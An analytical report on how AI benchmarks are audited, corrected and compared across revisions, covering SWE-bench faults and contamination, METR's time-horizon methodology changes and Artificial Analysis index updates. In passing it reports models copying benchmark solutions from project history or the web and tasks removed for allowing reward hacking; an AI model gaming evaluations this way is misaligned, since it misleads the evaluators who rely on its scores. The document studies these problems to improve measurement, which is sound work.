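OpenAI found faults in 82 of the 138 tasks it audited, or 59.4%, but it chose tasks that a model often failed, so this is not the error rate for the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, which is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%.

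METR's study of the same benchmark seems to point the other way. METR had project maintainers review 31 patches (proposed code changes) that the tests had rejected, covering 27 tasks. They found a wrongly rejected patch on only one task (3.7%), though with so few tasks, the true rate could be as high as 19%. The two organisations' figures can also differ because OpenAI counted tasks with faulty tests, while METR counted good patches that failed, and a patch that fails a faulty test may itself be bad.

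OpenAI also checked whether models had already seen the test tasks or their answers. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which suggested that it had seen the answers. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out memorised details. Another AI judge checked that GPT-5's questions hadn't given away the answer, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published. All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions, and Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

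These examples show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI nevertheless stopped reporting results on the benchmark, urged other developers to do the same and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

### Why passed items need checking too

An audit that examines only failures can only raise the score. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 items and fails 40. The auditors examine the 40 failures, find that 10 are faulty and drop them. The score rises from 60% to

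60 / (100 − 10) = 66.7%.

Now suppose that 6 of the passed items were faulty too, perhaps because their tests were lenient. Dropping both groups gives

(60 − 6) / (100 − 10 − 6) = 54/84 = 64.3%.

The one-sided audit overstated the score by 2.4 points, and the error could have been larger. A quarter of the failed items were faulty. If a quarter of the passed items had been faulty too, the corrected score would have been 45/75, or 60%. Removing faulty items changes the score only if the fault rate differs between passed and failed items, and nobody can tell whether it does by checking only one group.

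On SWE-bench Verified, the top score of 80.9% means passing about 405 of the 500 tasks. If a model with that score failed all 82 faulty tasks, removing them would raise its score to about 97%. If it passed 31 of them, as GPT-5.2 did with the 31 almost impossible tasks, its new score would be about 89%. The difference between these two estimates is larger than the progress made in six months.

Auditing failures is still a sensible way to find tests that reject good work, and OpenAI was trying to explain why models failed. But an evaluator who wants a corrected score has to check the passes by the same standard. If checking every pass is impractical, a random sample will do. Finding 3 faults among 30 randomly chosen passes would suggest about 6 among all 60. It also helps if reviewers don't know which items the model passed, because people look harder for excuses when they know there was a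 failure.

### SWE-bench Pro

The LessWrong audit *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* appeared the day after OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro. Its author checked 100 tasks chosen at random, so the sample wasn't limited to failures. The audit reports lenient tests as one of the most common faults, with many tests barely checking the feature the task asks for.

OpenAI later audited the benchmark's 731 public tasks, after the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that read each task's instructions and tests together with models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.

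OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In the first, AI agents inspected the code, ran the tests and studied how models had failed, and then a researcher made the final judgment. This process identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this review identified 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged, so the true figure could be higher.

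The engineers also disagreed with the agents about which faults were common. They gave lenient tests as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, against 4.1% for the agents. That still leaves about 25% of the benchmark with faults that mostly make tasks harder to pass without cheating. If all of those tasks were impossible, a model could score no more than about 75% without cheating. The best model had scored 80.3%, so either some of the tasks can be passed despite their faults, or models are getting the answers some other way.

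According to Hyrax (2026), researchers at Cursor, which makes a programming tool, found that 63% of Opus 4.8's successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro came from the project's history or the public web. When Cursor blocked access to both, the score fell only from 87.1% to 73.0%, so the model could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking up the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because models copied solutions.

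OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro less than five months after making it. In the meantime, the Center for AI Safety had also moved its public dashboard to the benchmark.

### Repair, removal or retirement

Repairing an item keeps it in the test, but the evaluator has to work out which old results are still usable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two repairs from January 2026. One problem had a faulty grader, so Epoch re-graded the stored answers, and GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2 gained credit. The other problem statement was wrong, which meant the models had answered the wrong question. Epoch couldn't use their old answers and had to run the problem again.

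It re-ran the second problem only for models that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. This saved money, but weaker models had no chance to get credit for the corrected problem. The unfairness was probably slight, since only GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 solved it. The two repairs together raised GPT-5.2 Pro's score by about 4 points.

Removing items takes less work, because the evaluator can drop them from old results without running anything. But it makes the test smaller and the score noisier. The faulty items also may not be typical. If long, complicated problems are more likely to contain mistakes, removing the faulty ones leaves an easier test, so scores would rise even if the faults had not affected them. Removal is therefore best kept for items that experts can't repair with confidence. Epoch removed only 12 problems and corrected 135.

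Either remedy calls for a new version number, so that readers can tell which test produced a score. Epoch went from version 1.1.3 to 1.1.4 for the January repairs and to version 2 for the large correction. It also kept the old results online, on a page marked as old. Without a version number, a reader could mistake GPT-5.5's jump on Tier 4 for an improvement in the model.

Retiring a benchmark makes most sense when its solutions have leaked, because better tests can't remove what a model learned in training. It may also be right when fixing the faults would take more work than writing new tasks. Epoch AI has taken a middle course with SWE-bench Verified, labelling the benchmark "Flawed" but still publishing results. It also blocks network access and deletes the later project history so that models can't look up the fix. These restrictions stop models from copying solutions during the test,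 but not from using memorised ones.

The replacement for a retired benchmark also needs an audit before anyone recommends it. SWE-bench Pro drew its tasks from project histories much as SWE-bench Verified had, so it was likely to have some of the same faults. OpenAI now calls for tasks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

In mathematics, another option is to replace the answer key with software that checks proofs. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a benchmark of 68 problems in which models write proofs in Lean, a programming language that makes this checking possible. Someone must still translate each problem into Lean correctly. Epoch had AI translate 18 of the 68 and acknowledges that errors may remain.

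### Can models help to correct their own test?

Epoch and OpenAI both used AI to look for faults, which could bias the corrections in models' favor. If a model flags a problem whenever its answer differs from the key, the review will find wrong keys that lower models' scores but miss those that raise them. If the reviewers then defer to the model, they may also replace some correct keys with wrong ones. The audit would again be one-sided, and scores would rise too far.

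The auditors had some protection against this. Epoch waited for human review before publishing corrected scores. OpenAI's five engineers judged each task from its description, tests and reference solution before seeing the AI's analysis, and OpenAI sent disagreements for further review. The engineers called more tasks broken than the agents did, which suggests that the agents weren't inventing excuses for failed models.

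However, the engineers saw only tasks that the automated filter had flagged, so their work can expose false alarms but not faults that the filter missed. Mixing in some unflagged tasks without telling the engineers would have tested for both. The random sample on LessWrong partly fills this gap, though its analyses also relied on an AI model, Claude.

Commercial interests make the objection more serious. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, owns them and can see the solutions to all but 50 held-out questions. However, the rankings stayed similar after the correction, whereas OpenAI's models should have moved up if the correction had favoured the company. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place on version 2, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

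Some evidence also suggests that OpenAI's access hadn't helped its models before the correction. Epoch AI reports that five of the eight Tier 4 problems GPT-5 Pro solved were among the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see. If access made no difference, one would expect about three. Eight problems are too few to settle the question, and stable rankings can't rule out a bias that helps every model equally. Still, using models to find faults seems better than leaving the faults in place, because Epoch's earlier human check had suggested errors in 5% of problems, not 42%.

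### When the test is sound but the claim is too strong

Some apparent faults are errors in how people interpret a score. A model that scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified has passed the tests on 60% of the tasks, but the projects' maintainers would not necessarily accept 60% of its work.

In a March 2026 study, METR measured the difference by having four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 patches by five AI models, without telling them who or what had written the code. Because maintainers can be inconsistent, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would therefore get an adjusted score of 50%.

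After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower than on the automated tests. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to check. Others broke different parts of the program or failed to fix the bug. This second group suggests that the tests were too lenient, so the benchmark's faults account for part of the gap.

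For the complaints about style, there is no answer key to repair and no reason to change the old scores. The evaluator should describe them as the share of tasks on which a model's code passed the tests, and should measure acceptance separately if readers care about it. METR cautions that the lower scores don't show that the models can't write acceptable code, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a review.

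## How can results from before and after a change be compared?

After an evaluator changes its method, readers can't interpret a difference between old and new scores until someone has measured the effect of the change. The evaluator can re-score stored runs, re-run old models, test a few models under both methods, or mark a break and start a new series. METR's time horizon is a good case for examining these options because METR changed its tasks, harness and statistics within five weeks in early 2026 and published a lot about each change. There may be no conversion factor between old and new scores, since the same change raised one model's horizon by 55% and lowered another's by 57%.

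### Ways to connect old and new scores

Re-scoring is usually the easiest option, since someone only has to apply the new rule to the stored runs. It works if the change affects how answers are judged but not what the model was asked. For example, Epoch AI could re-grade old answers to the FrontierMath problem whose grader was faulty, but not to the one whose problem statement was faulty. A mistake in the statistics is even easier to fix, because the evaluator only has to recalculate. METR's full analysis takes roughly 300,000 curve fits, according to one of the measure's main authors at METR, but none of them requires running an AI model.

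Re-running models requires a full evaluation of each one. METR's web page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes six attempts at each task, or roughly 1,000 runs, followed by checks for cheating and a human review of suspicious runs. This typically takes at least one to two weeks per model. At that pace, re-running 33 models one after another would take at least 33 weeks.

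A model cannot be re-run once its developer has withdrawn it. Even available models can be a problem if they are very old. METR's current scaffold expects a model to call tools and would have needed significant changes to run GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so their new scores would have come from a different setup.

A bridging run tests fewer models but uses both methods, so the evaluator has to do it while the old system still works and the models are still available. METR ran an early GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1-preview on its new tasks in its old harness just before the models became unavailable. The models should range from weak to strong, because a change that helps weak models may hurt strong ones, or the reverse.

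If none of this is possible, the evaluator can mark a break in the series. This takes no extra work and is always honest, but readers lose the trend across the break, and the trend is the main thing they want from a measure like METR's.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR has skilled people attempt a task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length, t. If it has no usable human times, an expert or researcher estimates the length. An AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

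p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the predicted chance of success. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. For each model, METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most likely. It also weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, a group of similar tasks, so a family of four counts as much as two unrelated tasks.

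Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

80% horizon = h(1/4)^(1/β)

If the 50% horizon h is 12 hours and the slope β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 11 minutes. If β is 1, it is 3 hours. A change in the slope can therefore more than double the 80% horizon without changing the 50% horizon. Both horizons come from the same two fitted numbers, so they are not independent measurements. If a model gets better at only the hardest tasks, the curve flattens and its 80% horizon can fall.

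METR calculates its confidence intervals by redrawing task families, tasks and attempts at random many times and refitting the curve each time. The intervals therefore mostly reflect how much the estimate would change with a different set of tasks.

### The change of January 2026

In January 2026, METR replaced Time Horizon 1.0 (TH1) with Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). It added 73 tasks and removed 15, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It also changed the definition or human time of 53 of the original tasks and left 102 unchanged. The tasks it removed or altered mostly had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or openings for reward hacking. At the same time, METR moved from Vivaria, a harness it had built, to Inspect, an open-source one from the UK AI Security Institute.

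METR published old and new estimates side by side. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 [110–1,268] | 320 [170–729] | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 [68–281] | 214 [117–480] | +55% |
| o3 | 94 [48–165] | 121 [74–201] | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 [44–144] | 101 [58–170] | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 [28–94] | 60 [32–106] | +7% |
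| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 [4.0–16.1] | 3.6 [1.6–7.5] | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 [2.5–10.3] | 3.5 [1.6–6.9] | −35% |

No single factor converts the old values into the new ones. Applying GPT-5's 55% increase to the November 2023 GPT-4 would give 13 minutes, but the new estimate is under 4 minutes. A factor that depended on the model's strength wouldn't work well either, since GPT-5's percentage increase was five times that of the stronger Opus 4.5.

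The large falls in GPT-4's time horizon may exaggerate the change in its performance. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Both GPT-4 estimates lie in that range, where a small change in performance can move a horizon a long way.

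METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had TH1 values. Some of the others were no longer available or didn't suit the new scaffold. METR skipped others because they had been far from the frontier at release and were unlikely to affect the trend. Skipping those models was a sensible way to save money, but it can mislead anyone comparing individual models. On the old tasks, xAI's Grok 4 had a TH1 horizon of 109 minutes and o3 had one of 94, a difference well within the error bars. Grok 4 had no TH1.1 estimate in the January release, so comparing its old figure with o3's new one of 121 minutes makes Grok 4 look weaker.

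The larger suite narrowed the intervals around the estimates for strong models. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimate, mainly because the number of tasks of 8 hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 tasks (16%), compared with 6 of the original 14 (43%). The other tasks' lengths were estimated, and the intervals don't include the uncertainty in those estimates.

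### What happened to the trend

Most readers use METR's chart for its trend, and the effect of the change on the trend depends on the starting date:

| Period | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

The near-perfect agreement since 2019 is less reassuring because both trend lines use the same estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR had no new estimates for models from before 2023, so it reused the old ones. Those three points cover the first half of the period and keep the line from moving much. For models from 2023 onward, each method has its own estimates. The new ones are lower for the older models and higher for the newer ones, which makes the line steeper.

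METR describes the change in doubling time from 165 to 131 days as 20% more rapid progress. The doubling time is about 20% shorter, which means 26% more doublings per year. Horizons grew about 4.6-fold per year by the old method and 6.9-fold by the new one. The sets of models also differ somewhat, so the changes to the tasks and harness may not explain all of the difference.

METR notes that the new doubling time lies within the old confidence interval, but explains that this is weak evidence of agreement. The interval shows how much the result would vary with an entirely new set of tasks. Because the two suites share 155 tasks, their results should agree much more closely than that. METR concludes that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and that TH1.1 therefore measures a slightly different quantity.

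Most of the difference between METR's old and new doubling times comes from the choice of period. Under the old method, looking only at models since 2024 shortens the doubling time from 196 days to 109. The new method shortens it further, to 89 days. Some readers nevertheless took the revision as news about AI. A 2026 forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, compared the new pace with the old figure of one doubling every seven months, and said the most relevant news in the update was that METR's estimates of progress had "gotten a lot faster".

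### Separating the harness from the tasks

Because METR changed the tasks and the harness together, the old and new estimates alone can't show which one mattered. METR ran five models on the old tasks in both harnesses, and three of them on the new tasks in both harnesses too. The horizons are in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
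|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | | |

Switching the harness to Inspect changed the horizon by from −35% (GPT-4o) to +34% (Sonnet 4.5) on the old tasks, but made almost no difference on the new ones. METR concludes that the harness explains a relatively small share of the revisions. Results from the three models tested on the new tasks support this, but none of these models is stronger than o3, and readers care most about the strongest models.

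The results for o3 show why it can be hard to split a change into parts. The new tasks raised its horizon by 23% in Vivaria and by 53% in Inspect. Neither figure alone gives the effect of the tasks, because that effect seems to depend on the harness. Some of the difference is probably chance, since a model doesn't solve the same tasks every time.

METR compared two harnesses, Vivaria and Inspect, with a paired test, which is better than checking whether the confidence intervals overlap. Those intervals are wide mostly because the choice of tasks is uncertain, but both harnesses used the same tasks, so comparing each task with itself removes that source of noise. On this test, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, even though the confidence intervals for their time horizons overlapped a great deal. Of the 170 tasks, 51 had higher scores in Vivaria and 31 in Inspect, but only 3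 of these differences were statistically significant, fewer than one would expect by chance.

The models with the biggest revisions had no full bridging run, so GPT-5's 55% rise could come from the tasks, the harness or luck, as could the 57% fall of the November 2023 GPT-4. The March 2023 GPT-4, which fell by 35%, appears to be one of the two models that METR ran on the new tasks in the old harness. If so, the new harness can't be responsible for its fall.

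METR's new suite both corrects faulty tasks and adds new ones, and these changes call for different responses from readers. Comparing estimates based only on the 155 shared tasks, before and after their repair, would also have shown how much of each revision came from fixing mistakes.

### The mistake corrected on March 3

All the horizons above contain a statistical mistake that METR found later. Instead of choosing the h and β that best fitted the data, METR's software had been maximising

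C × (fit to the data) − β², with C = 10.

The β² term penalizes steep slopes. Statisticians often add such a term, a technique called regularization, to stop a model from fitting noise in a small dataset. Here it pulled every slope toward zero, which made every curve a little too shallow. METR says pulling the slopes toward zero was not well motivated.

A shallower curve moves the 50% horizon in different directions for strong and weak models. A strong model passes most of the tasks in the suite, so the data determine its curve at short and medium lengths, but its 50% point lies at longer lengths, where there are few tasks. Suppose it solves 80% of 2-hour tasks. A curve through that point with a slope of 1 reaches 50% at 8 hours, while one with a slope of 0.9 falls more slowly and reaches 50% at about 9 hours 20 minutes.

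A weak model fails most of the tasks, so the data fix its curve at task lengths above its 50% horizon. If it solves 20% of 16-minute tasks, a slope of 1 puts its 50% horizon at 4 minutes, and a slope of 0.9 puts it at about 3 minutes 26 seconds. The real fit uses every task at once, but the effect is the same. The penalty therefore raised the 50% horizons of strong models, lowered those of weak models, and had the least effect on those in the middle. It generally lowered 80% horizons for all models.

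METR removed the effect on March 3, 2026, by raising C from 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty too small to matter. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's fell 17%, from about 14.5 hours when METR added the model on February 20 to 11 hours 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon rose from 1 hour 3 minutes to about 1 hour 10 minutes. METR did not have to rerun any models, so it could correct the results of withdrawn models as easily as those of current ones.

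The correction is small compared with the uncertainty. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the corrected figure. But the mistake made the whole trend look steeper, because it raised the figures for strong models and lowered those for weak ones. Random noise would tend to average out over many models.

On the January figures, horizons rose from 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, or 6.5 doublings. By a rough calculation, taking 20% off the top figure removes 0.3 of a doubling, which lengthens the average doubling time by about 5%. Raising the weak models' horizons would lengthen it a little more. The combined effect is modest compared with the 21% drop in doubling time that came with the new suite and harness.

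### The same runs under other reasonable analyses

Finding one mistake raised the question of what else in the analysis was moving the results. METR answered it in a note with data up to March 20, which refits the existing runs in many different ways. Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive model, because it was closest to the limit of what the tasks could measure:

| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Change |
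|---|---|---|
| Corrected standard method | 11 h 59 min | |
| Lengths capped at 8 hours | about 10 to 11 h | −10 to −15% |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as solved | about 9 h | −25% |
| One slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min | −30% |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | −36% |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | −40% |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min | −55% |

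Counting every task under 15 minutes as solved can only improve Opus 4.6's record, yet it lowers the model's 50% horizon by a quarter. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there have a large effect on the fit. They flatten the whole curve, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Without them, the curve is steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubles to over 2 hours.

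METR tried about a dozen alternative curves to reduce this problem. Some assume that even a strong model fails one trivial task in 200, while others use a different shape or no fixed shape. The reasonable ones moved Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. The horizons of most other models moved less.

METR compared the curves by leaving out one task family at a time, fitting each curve to the rest and predicting the results on the missing family. The version with one slope for all models made the best predictions. METR's headline figure still comes from the version with a separate slope for each model, which makes new figures easier to compare with old ones. However, a reader who wants the best single estimate has good reason to prefer a figure closer to 8 hours than 12.

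Noise in the task lengths is harder to deal with. The note estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. The tasks listed as longest are therefore likely to be ones whose length somebody overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To guess what the horizons would be without noise, METR added more noise to the data, measured how much the horizons rose and extrapolated backwards. It has little confidence in the answer. Adding about as much noise as the data already contain raised the horizons by anywhere from 0% to 150%.

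About 15% of the tasks in METR's suite are public, so a model might have seen them in training. Dropping them changes most models' 50% time horizons by 5–10%, but shortens Opus 4.6's by almost five hours. Almost all of that drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, five of which are in the suite. On four of those five, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0–50% of attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is just good at this kind of task.

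Those few tasks also account for much of Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5.2, the previous leader. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that the 12-hour estimate was twice GPT-5.2's, and that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact. If removing the public tasks changed GPT-5.2's estimate by the usual 5–10%, Opus 4.6's lead would shrink from 100% to between 10% and 30%. A choice of analysis can therefore change the comparison between two models even when it applies to both.

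METR concludes that reasonable choices generally give results inside the confidence interval and that task selection is a bigger source of uncertainty. That seems right, although combining several choices can move the result to the edge. Using only private tasks, assuming occasional failures on trivial tasks and adjusting for noise gives 5 hours 9 minutes, just below the interval's lower end. Most of the alternatives also lower the 50% horizon, so treating 12 hours as the middle of the plausible range would be a mistake. The interval alone, with its upper end at 66 hours, doesn't show this.

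Publishing several analyses takes little extra work when the runs already exist, and it shows readers which conclusions depend on a disputable choice. METR did something similar in June with its three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. The method works best when the evaluator names one analysis as the headline in advance and explains the assumptions behind each alternative. However, if every analysis uses the same human times, as most of METR's do, an error in those times will affect all of them, so their agreement is little evidence that the results are correct.

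### How well METR documented the changes

For the January change, METR did most of what an outside reader could want. It published the old and new estimates together, counted the tasks it had added and removed, explained why it had left out 19 models, and ran the two harnesses side by side. It also put the data for both versions in a public repository, and its page still lets readers switch between them. The public data let outsiders such as Fithian redo the analysis with different assumptions.

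The March correction came with much less explanation. The full entry in the page's dated log reads: "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." Someone who had quoted 14.5 hours the day before could tell that something had changed, but not which models were affected, in which direction or by how much. The later note gave these details at least 17 days after the correction. The figure had drawn public attention before it was corrected. On February 25, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that METR's latest results had taken the mood around the chart "from feverish to panicked".

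METR also kept the name TH1.1 for both sets of numbers, so "Opus 4.6's horizon on TH1.1" can mean 14.5 or 12 hours, depending on the date. Calling the corrected version 1.1.1, in line with the International Network's advice on numbering bug fixes, would have avoided this. The log also has no entry for the January change, the larger of the two revisions, though the page links to the announcement elsewhere.

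The May 8 entry is better. It records that METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and notes in one sentence that METR now considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so readers know which measurements they can no longer rely on.

### What remains in dispute

Outsiders find the human times the hardest part of the measure to check. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

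The two findings are compatible, because multiplying every human time by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. But ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and could make growth look slower than it is. The published data don't show whether this happened, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data that would.

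METR also ignores failed human attempts when it estimates how long a task takes. Including them raises the horizons by 28–47% in ErnestScribbler's analysis, but METR's adjustment for noise lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by about a third. Making only one of these corrections might move an estimate further from the truth, which is a reason to be careful about fixing known biases one at a time.

Fithian's finding about short tasks points to a more basic problem, which is that a tenfold rise in task length from 30 minutes to 5 hours requires a much larger gain in ability than one from 3 to 30 minutes. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size of the kind the Celsius scale has. If so, the revised doubling time describes human working hours on METR's tasks, and readers should hesitate to conclude from it that capability itself is growing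 faster.

Other critics object to what the tasks represent, an objection that statistical corrections can't answer. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are contrived and that METR measured human times on a very small, biased sample of people. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the chart with data from inside AI companies. In that data, models reach 80% success on tasks of around 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after his own adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview is about 4 hours. The comparison is loose because the companies' tasks are different and their staff know the work far better than METR's contractors do. Still, the gap is many times larger than any revision METR made in early 2026.

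METR has since begun to change the tasks again, in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. In one of the new tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Older models never attempted these tasks, so there are no old runs to re-score. To connect the new results to TH1.1, METR needs to test some of the same models on both sets of tasks, including weak models that their developers may soon withdraw.

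## Does it matter that a change came after an unwelcome result?

Even if an evaluator fixes a real fault and documents the fix thoroughly, readers may still wonder why it looked for the fault when it did. If evaluators investigate only the results they dislike, even valid corrections push published scores in one direction.

Suppose an evaluator tests 100 models. Hidden faults lower 25 of the scores by 3 points and raise another 25 by 3 points, and the remaining 50 are right, so the average error is zero. The evaluator investigates only the 25 scores that look too low and correctly fixes each one. Now 75 scores are right instead of 50, but the 25 inflated scores remain, so the average is 0.75 points too high. An audit that examines only failed test items creates the same upward bias within a single benchmark.

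### Choosing among sound settings

The same bias can arise without any faults. Suppose there are five equally sound ways to run a test, and their scores differ only through independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. An evaluator who tries all five and reports the best will overstate the model's score on average by

excess = c × 2 points,

where c is the expected maximum of that many draws from a standard normal distribution. For five settings the excess is about 2.3 points, as it is for the best of five repeated runs.

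| Settings tried | c | Average excess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.564 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 1.163 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 1.539 | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 1.867 | 3.7 points |

The first few alternatives tried cause most of the bias in the final score, and they also distort comparisons between models. If two models are equally good, but one is scored on the best of five settings and the other on a single setting, the first will score higher five times in six.

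An evaluator can produce part of this effect without comparing settings. Say the model's true score is 70 and the evaluator expects about 70. If the first score is 70 or more, the evaluator publishes it. If it is lower, the evaluator suspects the setting, switches to another sound one and publishes the new score, whatever it is. Scores published after the first run average 71.6 and those published after a switch average 70, so the published score is 0.8 points too high on average.

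Real settings share the same tasks, so they also share some noise, which makes the excess smaller. But settings can also differ for reasons other than noise. ARC Prize's two harnesses, for example, differed by 36 to 80 points. In such cases, picking the best setting can matter far more than this arithmetic suggests.

Statisticians have studied this problem mostly in psychology and medicine. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that it can affect a researcher who runs only one analysis and isn't fishing for a result, if different data would have led the researcher to a different analysis. For example, an evaluator might see a model fail ten tasks, inspect them and exclude three for good reasons. If the model had passed those tasks, the evaluator would probably never have inspected or excluded them.

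In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated the effect of four ordinary freedoms that researchers have, such as choosing between two outcome measures and collecting more data after looking at the results. When researchers used all four, the chance of finding a "significant" effect where none existed rose from 5% to 61%.

### Artificial Analysis and GPT-6 Astra

Artificial Analysis combines about ten benchmarks into a weighted average called the Intelligence Index, which many people use to rank models. In September 2026 it changed the index twice within days of a major model launch, and the changes moved the new model from well behind the leader to level with it.

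In the previous update, version 4.1.1 on August 6, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI models that graded three of the benchmarks with a new grader, chosen for its agreement with human judgment. It reported that most models' scores changed by less than a point and none by more than 2.7.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Artificial Analysis first scored it at 61 on version 4.1.1 of its index, level with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 66. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* appears to preserve the firm's original verdict that Astra used fewer tokens than Sol for similar performance.

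Version 4.2 followed on September 4. Artificial Analysis (2026) added AA-Briefcase, its own test of long office projects, and GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning over long professional documents. It dropped GPQA Diamond as saturated, corrected answer keys in one benchmark, and stopped another from failing programs that were slow but correct. By September 9, the firm had moved to version 4.3, which replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, with the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0. It also replaced a test of banking customer service with AutomationBench-AA, which covers a broader range of business tasks.

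| Index version | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 66 | 61 | 61 |
| 4.2 | 57 | 55 | about 51 |
| 4.3 | 53 | 53 | 47 |

Scores fell across the field, as one would expect with harder tests. An earlier redesign in January had lowered the top score from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. The changes could still have favored some models, because scores fell by different amounts. Fable 5.1 lost 13 points, Sol lost 14 and Claude Opus 5 lost 12, while Astra lost only 8.

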